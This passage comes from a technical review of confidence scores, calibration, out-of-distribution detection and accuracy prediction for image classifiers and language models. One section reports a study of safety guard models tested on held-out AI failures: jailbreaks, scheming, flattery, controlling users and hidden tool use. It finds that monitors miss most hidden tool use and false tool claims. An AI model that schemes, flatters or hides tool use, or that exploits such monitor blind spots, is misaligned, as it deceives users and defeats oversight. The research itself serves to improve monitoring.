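| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| SIRC | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Shin and Kim argue that these distances mostly measure how well the input fits one class rather than another, which softmax already captures. In one experiment, measuring distances to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised AUROC by 0.056 when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.002 when they combined it with softmax.

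Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from the remainder of the input's features to the 100th-nearest remainder among training images of the predicted class. CANARY converts this distance and the softmax value into percentiles, s_r and s_m, with higher values for more trustworthy inputs. The final score is

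S = w · log s_m + (1 − w) · log s_r

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images and was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks. With w = 0.9, lowering s_r from 0.5 to 0.01 has the same effect as lowering s_m from 0.80 to 0.52. Very unusual features therefore lower an input's confidence somewhat, but softmax still has the most influence.

CANARY matched or improved on softmax on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests across five networks. In the worst case, its AUROC was 0.0002 lower. The average improvements were small for strong networks, at 0.001 for the ViT-B/16 and 0.009 for the EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose softmax value ranked answers less well gained about five times as much from CANARY.

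CANARY cannot detect an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class. If the features of a dog image resemble those of an ordinary cat in every direction, both its softmax value for "cat" and its distance to the training images of cats will look normal.

### When OOD detection should stay separate

Error labels are the right test for a score that is only used to decide whether to accept an answer. Xia and Bouganis point out that a system making only this decision doesn't need to distinguish OOD inputs from ordinary mistakes, because it should reject both. But rejected inputs often need further handling. A person can label the curled-up animal "cat" or "dog", whereas a fox requires a new label and perhaps new training data. An engineer who wants to log unfamiliar inputs and extend the system needs a score that separates the two cases.

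Some detection tasks have no answers to check. A factory may want to notice unusual parts without sorting them into classes, and a scientist may want to find unusual objects in unlabelled images. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is appropriate for such tasks. Their criticism concerns detectors whose stated purpose is to catch a classifier's errors.

Separate OOD tests also remain valid when the classifier changes. If a hospital retrains its network, the network gets some scans right that it used to get wrong, so the old error labels no longer apply, but retraining doesn't change which scans came from a new machine. A log of such scans can alert the hospital to a change before anyone has labelled them, provided that the detector responds to the difference. It may not, as Li, Lu and colleagues showed for features learned by classifiers. In the example with fog, a perfect log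 would show that 20% of the photographs are foggy, but the engineer would still need other evidence to learn that the network is right on 80% of them.

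## What do confidence estimates measure in language models?

Unlike a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can word the same correct answer in thousands of ways. It can also write "I don't know". As a result, it is less clear which inputs should count as OOD, and several numbers could serve as the confidence of an answer.

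### Outside which distribution?

Developers first train a language model to predict text from much of the internet (*pretraining*), then adjust it on a smaller collection of conversations and tasks (*post-training*). The model therefore has at least two training distributions, and an input can be common in one and absent from the other. For example, insecure code is common on the web but may be missing from the conversations used to teach the model how to behave.

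The pretraining data make a poor reference for an OOD detector because they contain something similar to almost any text a tester might write, so hardly anything would count as unfamiliar. Researchers use narrower references instead, and some choose the post-training or fine-tuning set. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) do this for safety monitors in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, because they believe models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training.

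In-distribution can also be defined by the declared task, much as Ming and colleagues proposed for image models. A bank's assistant could then treat a request for a poem as OOD, even though the underlying model has trained on millions of poems. If the bank's fine-tuning conversations included a few poems, the same request would be in-distribution under a definition based on the fine-tuning data. Under either definition, the assistant may write a good poem but answer an ordinary question about fees incorrectly.

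New-class shift has no exact counterpart here, because a language model can always write "I don't know", which is sometimes the best answer.

### How likely is the wording?

At each step, a language model computes a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer a with tokens a_1, …, a_n, given the question x, is the product

P(a | x) = p(a_1 | x) · p(a_2 | x, a_1) · … · p(a_n | x, a_1, …, a_{n−1})

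Long answers have small products, so researchers often use the *perplexity*, which corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log P(a | x))

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 1.67. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

The probability a language model gives an answer measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It is Paris" 30%, "The capital is Paris" 15% and "Lyon" 5%. It puts 95% of the probability on the right city, but no single answer gets more than 50%. Conversely, if most web pages misattribute a quotation, a model that predicts web text perfectly will give the wrong name a high probability.

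### Asking the model

A user can ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides such a response into three parts: a reasoning trace r, an answer a and a number c between 0 and 1. The model generates c as text, after r and a.

The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. It cites evidence that stated confidence is usually too high and that self-assessments that are informative on familiar data get worse under distribution shift. The argument applies best to models that haven't been specifically trained to state confidence, since developers can also train a model on how often its own answers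 were right.

The model's own judgement can also be read from its token probabilities. In a method that Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, the model first proposes an answer. It then receives the question together with that answer and has to say whether the answer is true. The confidence score is the probability of the token "true", whatever the model would go on to write. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses a version with "yes" and "no":

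c = P(yes | x, r, a) / (P(yes | x, r, a) + P(no | x, r, a))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and other tokens share the rest, c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This score is a more direct measure than perplexity of whether the answer is wrong, because it concerns the answer's truth instead of its wording. But the same network produces and checks the answer, so a falsehood it learned in training can affect both steps.

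Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer correctly. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. It treats confidence before the reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether the answer it gave is right.

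Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The ideal confidence before each attempt is 0.6. After the model has reasoned its way to an answer, the ideal confidence is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the other four.

### Agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second model then groups answers by meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution over these groups.

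Suppose ten answers to the question of when a bridge opened fall into three meanings: seven give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1928. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 · log 0.7 + 0.2 · log 0.2 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy of ten answers is highest when no two agree, at log 10, or 2.30 nats. If seven of the answers give the same year but all ten are worded differently, an entropy computed from the exact wording is still 2.30 nats.

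Now suppose the bridge opened in 1932 but all ten answers give 1923. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is −1 · log 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The method can therefore detect mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model repeats every time. An ensemble has a similar weakness when its members share an error, but its members come from separate training runs, while all ten answers here come from the same weights.

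High semantic entropy does not always mean an error. Ten answers to "Name a river in France" could name ten different rivers and all be right. The entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. If two answers must imply each other to be grouped together, "1932" and "the early 1930s" would count as different meanings, because the first implies the second but not the other way round.

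Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy of a model's answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33 nats, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples agree and the estimate is zero. More samples make this error less likely but require more compute.

### Reading the activations

A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from a network's activations. To build one for errors, a researcher collects questions with known answers, lets the language model answer them and records a vector of activations h for each answer. The probe learns weights w and an offset b so that

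c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. If w · h + b is 1.1, for example, c is 0.75. The probe needs no extra text from the model, so it is much cheaper than sampling ten answers.

A probe measures whether a model's activations resemble those that accompanied correct answers in the probe's training set. It might learn to recognise easy topics instead of correct answers, and then it could fail on a new topic. Lee and Kang found this kind of failure in image detectors with fitted weights for every feature, so a probe needs testing on types of question it wasn't trained on.

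A model's activations may contain information that it does not use well when stating its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state better-calibrated confidence and examined its activations at the point where it writes the number. Training mainly changed activations in the late layers. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already had the relevant signal and that training improved how the model turns it into a number.

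### Does training improve stated confidence?

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites a finding by Yoon and colleagues, from the same year, that models trained to reason were better calibrated, even without training aimed at confidence. The paper fine-tunes a model to state a confidence based on how well several of its sampled answers agree. This improved calibration, and the models began to check their own work without being shown how. However, the method shares a weakness with semantic entropy, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample is trained to be confident in that mistake.

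*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* instead rewards a model for justified confidence and penalises confident errors, after the reasoning is complete. Most of the remaining errors then came with low confidence, and the paper's strict measure of confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten, while reasoning accuracy did not fall. A user could catch most of these errors with a confidence threshold, but the result does not show that the same threshold would work for other kinds of question.

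The choice of metric affects which model looks better. Like the classifier that always reported 0.8, a language model can get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes. The *Brier score* (lower is better) avoids this problem by averaging (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

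The table compares two models that are each right on 80% of questions.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.3 if wrong | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Only the Brier score is better for the second model, whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It also gives a model no reason to exaggerate. If its chance of being right is p and it states c, the expected score is

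p · (1 − c)² + (1 − p) · c² = (c − p)² + p · (1 − p)

which is lowest when c equals p.

Models taking *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, give a confidence with each answer. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam ranks models by accuracy and also reports their root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count more. When the exam appeared in 2025, leading models had low accuracy and were poorly calibrated.

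### How often do models guess?

A language model can show uncertainty by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. A grading model sorted the responses into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The paper's "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of wrong guesses, is

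guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that created the test, replaced it in October 2026 with a revised set of 3,000 questions. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table shows guessing rates on the revised set, from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

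| Model | Effort | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guess rate on the older questions fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, but on the revised set its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra. The guess rate also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

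Jackson and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of "knowledge calibration", but the guessing rate does not measure calibration in the usual sense. It uses no stated probabilities and leaves out all the correct answers. It also depends heavily on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on 20.

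| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| If at least 60% sure | 63 | 17 | 20 | 46% | 46 |
| If at least 90% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |

The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in all three rows. The net score is highest in the middle row because a right answer adds as much as a wrong one subtracts, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero.

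The guessing rate is also different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable, with 58% wrong compared with 56% for GPT-5, leaving aside partly correct answers.

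The same calculation changes how current models compare. On the revised set, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a guessing rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has an accuracy of 58% and a guessing rate of 11%. Of the answers each model gives, about 13% of Fable's and 7% of Carbon's are wrong, a much smaller difference than the one between their guessing rates.

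### Monitoring for unforeseen failures

Developers often run a second model, called a *guard model*, that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. It learns from labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of unsafe behaviour that those examples don't cover. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested whether OOD detectors can help, using a benchmark called MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution").

Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven known kinds of failure. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for each kind. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of these were false. The pretraining data may still contain similar text,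 so the failures are OOD only with respect to the later training.

They tried two main OOD detectors. One measures the perplexity of a conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other computes the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's final-layer activations for a conversation and its activations for safe training conversations. They added the OOD score to the guard model's score:

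combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

λ was set to the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so no examples of the held-out failures were used to choose it. The alarm threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
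|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
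| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The average includes the familiar kinds of failure. For the seven held-out kinds alone, it rises from 31% to 39% with both detectors. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. No monitor in the table catches a tenth of the failures in the last three categories. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations don't preserve distinctions that did not matter in its training, just as a cat-dog network represents a green dog the same way as a brown one.

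In tests with the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of OOD detection and a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model with 32 billion parameters without OOD detection. An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because the five models' scores were highly correlated.

The OOD detectors also flag harmless text that is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, while the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. Developers can make this fix with little effort once they know which harmless inputs cause false alarms, but until then users of an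 overlooked language would have most of their conversations flagged.

Feng and colleagues found a different trade-off when they combined the guard model with a second model's stated level of certainty that a conversation was acceptable. The average rose only to 41.2%, but the monitor flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

More varied training data helped guard models catch some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained each model on six of the seven held-out kinds and tested it on the seventh. To see whether variety itself helped, they compared the failures it caught with the combined catches of six models, each trained on just one of those six kinds. The model trained on all six did much better on scheming and hidden use of tools, but about the same on most of the others.

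If unforeseen failures are rare, most alarms will still be false. If a million conversations included 100 failures, spread evenly over the seven kinds, the guard model would catch about 31 of them and the version with both detectors about 39. Each would also flag about 10,000 safe conversations, even if every safe conversation resembled the training data.

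## Why does a confidence score not give accuracy under a condition?

A confidence score applies to one photograph, while accuracy in fog also depends on how often each kind of foggy photograph occurs. Suppose a network is right on 95% of photographs taken in mist and 50% of those taken in thick fog. Its accuracy in fog is 86% if 80% of the foggy photographs were taken in mist, and 72.5% if half were.

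Engineers may also need the accuracy figure before they have any images to score. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who needs to estimate an X-ray classifier's accuracy at a new hospital before using it there. The classifier can score X-rays the hospital already has, even without labels, but if the hospital is still choosing a scanner, there are no images to score.

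The outcome that matters may depend on many answers. Suppose a self-driving car makes 1,000 decisions per drive, gets 99.9% of them right and completes a drive only if it makes no mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, it completes 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its drives. If the mistakes come in groups of ten, all in the same drive, it completes 90%. The accuracy per decision is the same in both cases, so a correct average confidence would be the same too. In a real car, a mistake can also change what the camera sees next.

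### Ranking and level

If a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, its AUROC for detecting errors is 1 whether 10 or 40 of 100 answers are wrong. AUROC also depends on the order of the scores, not their values. Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that applying any strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.81 and 0.36, which are in the same order.

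Conversely, an accuracy of 80% on 100 answers does not identify the 20 wrong ones. It also does not show how often answers with a given score are right. Suppose half of a model's answers have a score of 0.75 and half have 0.25. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the two percentages are swapped, every score is off by 0.5, but the accuracy is still 50%. Afrin and Shihab prove that such pairs exist, with the same accuracy but different calibration.

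They also looked for a connection in practice, using language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. They fitted a correction to each judge's confidence on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations of judge and tasks. How badly the correction failed had a correlation of only 0.25 with the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. These estimates are imprecise because each task had 40 questions, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.55.

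Two conditions can have the same distribution of confidence scores and the same AUROC but very different accuracy. Suppose a network labels 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 foggy ones, and in each group it gives half the photographs a score of 0.96 and the other half 0.84.

| Condition | Right, score 0.96 | Right, score 0.84 | Mean score | AUROC for errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 480 of 500 | 420 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 90% |
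| Fog | 380 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 60% |

A threshold of 0.9 accepts 500 photographs taken in clear weather and 500 taken in fog, but 4% of the accepted answers are wrong in clear weather and 24% in fog. A method that uses only the scores must give the same accuracy estimate for both conditions.

### When the mean score equals the accuracy

Confidence does give accuracy under one assumption, which is that the scores are calibrated under the condition of interest. Let s be the score and c the condition. Splitting the answers by score gives

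P(ŷ = y | c) = Σ_p P(s = p | c) · P(ŷ = y | s = p, c)

If the scores are calibrated under c, the last factor equals p, so

P(ŷ = y | c) = Σ_p P(s = p | c) · p = mean score under c

For the clear photographs, the mean score is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.90, which is the true accuracy. For the foggy photographs, the mean score is also 0.90, but the scores are not calibrated, and the accuracy is 0.60.

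The assumption does not have to hold exactly. Afrin and Shihab prove that the difference between accuracy and mean score is never larger than the calibration error under the same condition:

|P(ŷ = y | c) − mean score| ≤ Σ_p P(s = p | c) · |P(ŷ = y | s = p, c) − p|

In fog, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30, which equals the difference between 0.90 and 0.60. If an engineer knew that the calibration error in fog was at most 0.05, the mean score would give the accuracy to within 5 percentage points. But the engineer would need labelled foggy photographs to measure the calibration error, and could use the same photographs to measure the accuracy directly.

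### Why calibration does not carry over

Engineers usually calibrate a network on data like its training data, but the calibration can fail on other data, even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9 to a set of validation photographs. Half are easy, and the network is right on all of them. The other half are hard, and it is right on 80%. It is therefore right on 90% of the set, which matches the score. If only the hard kind occurs under a new condition, the score is still 0.9 but the network is right on 80%. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models calibrated on one source often give unreliable confidence on another under covariate shift.

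*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far mean confidence was from true accuracy on new data. The table shows the average error in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling on data like the training data. Living-17 is a task with 17 kinds of living things, and its new subtypes are varieties absent from training.

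| Test | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes under shift | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 |

Temperature scaling helped in every row, and for the reviews the mean confidence was a good estimate of accuracy. But an engineer with only the calibrated confidences could not tell whether the estimate was off by 2 points or 26.

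Choosing the calibration method that does best on familiar data may not improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners in mammography and new staining methods for tissue samples. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, with and without shift.

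*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also found better results for newer image classifiers, partly because they were underconfident on familiar images. Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, but only slightly for these models, so it offset some of their underconfidence and left them better calibrated on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Their mean confidence may therefore estimate their accuracy under such a shift better than the older results suggest, but a stronger shift could make them overconfident.

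### The same inputs with different labels

No method can find the accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone without an assumption about the labels. Take a network and 1,000 unlabelled foggy photographs, and imagine two possible sets of correct labels. The network's answers match 900 labels in the first set and 600 in the second. The pixels are identical in both cases, so the logits, the features, the distances to the training data, the density estimates and the disagreement within an ensemble are identical too. A method that uses only these quantities must give the same estimate a in both cases, and

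|a − 0.9| + |a − 0.6| ≥ 0.3

so the estimate is off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

A person who looks at the photographs can rule out incorrect labels, since a dog in fog is still a dog, but doing so amounts to labelling the photographs. After a concept shift, such as a revised definition of a disease, the same scans can have different correct labels.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an engineer knows the training distribution perfectly, including its labels, and also knows the distribution of the new inputs. This information determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if the engineer's assumptions leave just one possible rule P(y | x) for the new labels. If two rules remain, one can construct a classifier that answers "cat" wherever the first rule makes "dog" more likely than the second does, and "dog" wherever the first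 makes it less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first rule, and the engineer cannot tell from the available data which rule is true. A particular network could still have the same accuracy under both rules, but the engineer would need another reason to believe that it does.

It follows that no single method works for every kind of shift. Suppose a network labels small animals "cat" and large ones "dog". Of 100 cats in the labelled data, 90 are small, and of 100 dogs, 40 are small, so the network is right on 150 of 200 animals, or 75%. At a new location, 80% of the animals are small instead of 65%. Two assumptions fit this observation:

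- **Covariate shift.** The share of cats among small animals is still 90/130, and the share of dogs among large ones is still 60/70. The accuracy is 0.8 × 90/130 + 0.2 × 60/70, or 73%.

- **Label shift.** Only the proportions of the two classes have changed, and 90% of cats and 40% of dogs are still small. Cats must then make up 80% of the animals, and the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%.

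Accuracy falls under the first assumption and rises under the second, although the unlabelled animals are the same. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which every classifier's error rate differs between the two assumptions.

### Which assumptions are enough

Under either assumption, the engineer could calculate the accuracy by reweighting the labelled examples to match the new proportions, as in the calculation for the animals. The labelled data must include every kind of input or class that occurs under the new condition.

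In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out that the training and new data rarely overlap when there are many possible inputs, as with photographs, because exactly the same input seldom occurs in both. Almost any labelling of the new inputs is then compatible with covariate shift.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) examines when an algorithm can learn a good classifier for new inputs from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift (a given input has the same label probabilities in the training and new data), a small distance between the training inputs and the new inputs, and a classifier in a limited set that does well on both. Covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions do not guarantee a good classifier. For every algorithm and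 every number of examples, there is a case satisfying those two assumptions in which the learned classifier has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

One example uses points on a line. The training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled "cat", while the new inputs lie at even multiples and are all labelled "dog". Every interval contains nearly the same share of each group, so the distance between the groups, measured by comparing intervals, is close to zero. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both groups, so no point changes its label. But a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on every training input and wrong on every new one. If the new inputs were also labelled "cat", the classifier would always be right, even though the unlabelled data would be identical.

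The remaining pair of assumptions is enough. For any classifier h in the set, Ben-David and colleagues cite the bound

|error of h on new inputs − error of h on training inputs| ≤ d + λ

where d is the distance between the two groups of inputs and λ is the smallest total error, on both groups together, that any classifier in the set achieves. If d is 0.04 and λ is 0.05, the two errors differ by at most 9 percentage points. An engineer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on the new labels. In the example with points on a line, d is almost zero and λ is almost one.

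Recent work extends these limits to other guarantees. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without restrictions on the new labels, every method that uses only unlabelled new inputs has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of two cases it cannot tell apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, without labels for any new inputs, sets of labels that are both small and reliable for every class also require a restriction on P(y | x).

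### Does accuracy fall with distance?

These proofs allow for labels that may never occur in practice. In real data, a larger change in the inputs might still cause a larger loss of accuracy. Guillory and colleagues tested this with 12 ImageNet classifiers. They measured the distance between ImageNet and altered versions of it in several ways, and for each measure fitted a line to predict the loss of accuracy from the distance. One measure, the *Fréchet distance*, compares the means and covariances of the features. Another is how well a separate classifier can be trained to tell the two datasets apart.

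The distances predicted accuracy well on kinds of artificial corruption not used to fit the line. The Fréchet distance had an average error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the mean confidence and 33 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. But on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches, the Fréchet distance did worse than the mean confidence, which had an average error of 9.2 points. Measures based on a second classifier were not significantly better than assuming no change, which gave an error of 23 points.

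Guillory and colleagues do not settle whether the distances lack the necessary information or the artificial corruptions were the wrong examples for fitting the line. In a further test, on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the distances did worse than the mean confidence even when the line was fitted on natural shifts instead. The mean confidence had an error of 48 points.

The direction in which data shift can affect accuracy more than the distance they move. Suppose a network has two features and answers "dog" if the first is positive and "cat" otherwise. The first feature has a mean of 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so the network is right on 84% of each. If a new camera adds 10 to the second feature of every photograph, the data move a distance of 10 and the accuracy stays at 84%. If the camera instead adds 1 to the first feature, the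 data move a distance of only 1, but the network is now right on 98% of dogs and 50% of cats, so with equal numbers of each the accuracy falls to 74%.

Distance from the training data can still improve a confidence-based estimate of accuracy. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found that a tissue classifier was wrong on most new images whose features lay in a region with few features from familiar images. They modified an existing confidence-based estimator to count an answer as wrong whenever the input's features lie unusually far from the training data. Across 13 tasks, this reduced the estimator's error by a median of 30%.

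The rule that distant inputs get wrong answers is an assumption about labels, and it does not always hold. When a classifier trained on photographs received paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, the distance check lowered the estimator's average error from 46 points to 26, which is still too large for most uses. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that under such heavy shifts the check can reject so many inputs that the accuracy estimate becomes far too low. They prefer this to overestimating accuracy, because a low estimate prompts someone to test the system on the new data.

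## How can accuracy under a new condition be predicted?

An engineer can predict a network's accuracy in fog from unlabelled foggy photographs, or from earlier test results and a description of the fog. Unlabelled inputs alone do not determine accuracy, so every method that uses them also needs an assumption about how the network's scores or answers relate to the missing labels.

### Counting the answers above a threshold

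*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, starts from labelled validation inputs like the training data. The engineer chooses a threshold t so that the share of these inputs with a score of at least t equals the network's accuracy on them. The prediction for a new condition c is then

predicted accuracy = share of unlabelled inputs from c with s(x) ≥ t

If the network is right on 90% of the validation inputs, t is the value that 10% of them fall below. If 25% of the foggy photographs fall below the same t, the predicted accuracy in fog is 75%.

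The method doesn't require every answer above t to be right. Splitting the answers into four groups shows what it does require:

predicted accuracy − true accuracy = P(wrong, s ≥ t) − P(right, s < t)

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 validation answers are wrong but above t, and 40 are right but below it. These counts are equal because of how t is chosen. In fog, suppose 250 of 1,000 answers fall below t, so the method predicts 75% accuracy, and 100 of those 250 are right. If 100 of the 750 answers above t are wrong, the counts are equal again and the prediction is correct. If 200 are wrong, the accuracy is only 65%. The method therefore overestimates accuracy when a condition produces many wrong answers above t without a similar number of right answers below it.

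### Subtracting a difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed correcting the network's accuracy by the change in its mean confidence:

predicted accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence on validation inputs − mean confidence on new inputs)

If a network has an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.92 on the validation inputs, and a mean confidence of 0.80 on the new inputs, its predicted accuracy on the new inputs is 0.90 − (0.92 − 0.80) = 0.78. The network was overconfident by 0.02 on the validation inputs, and the calculation assumes that it is overconfident by the same amount on the new ones.

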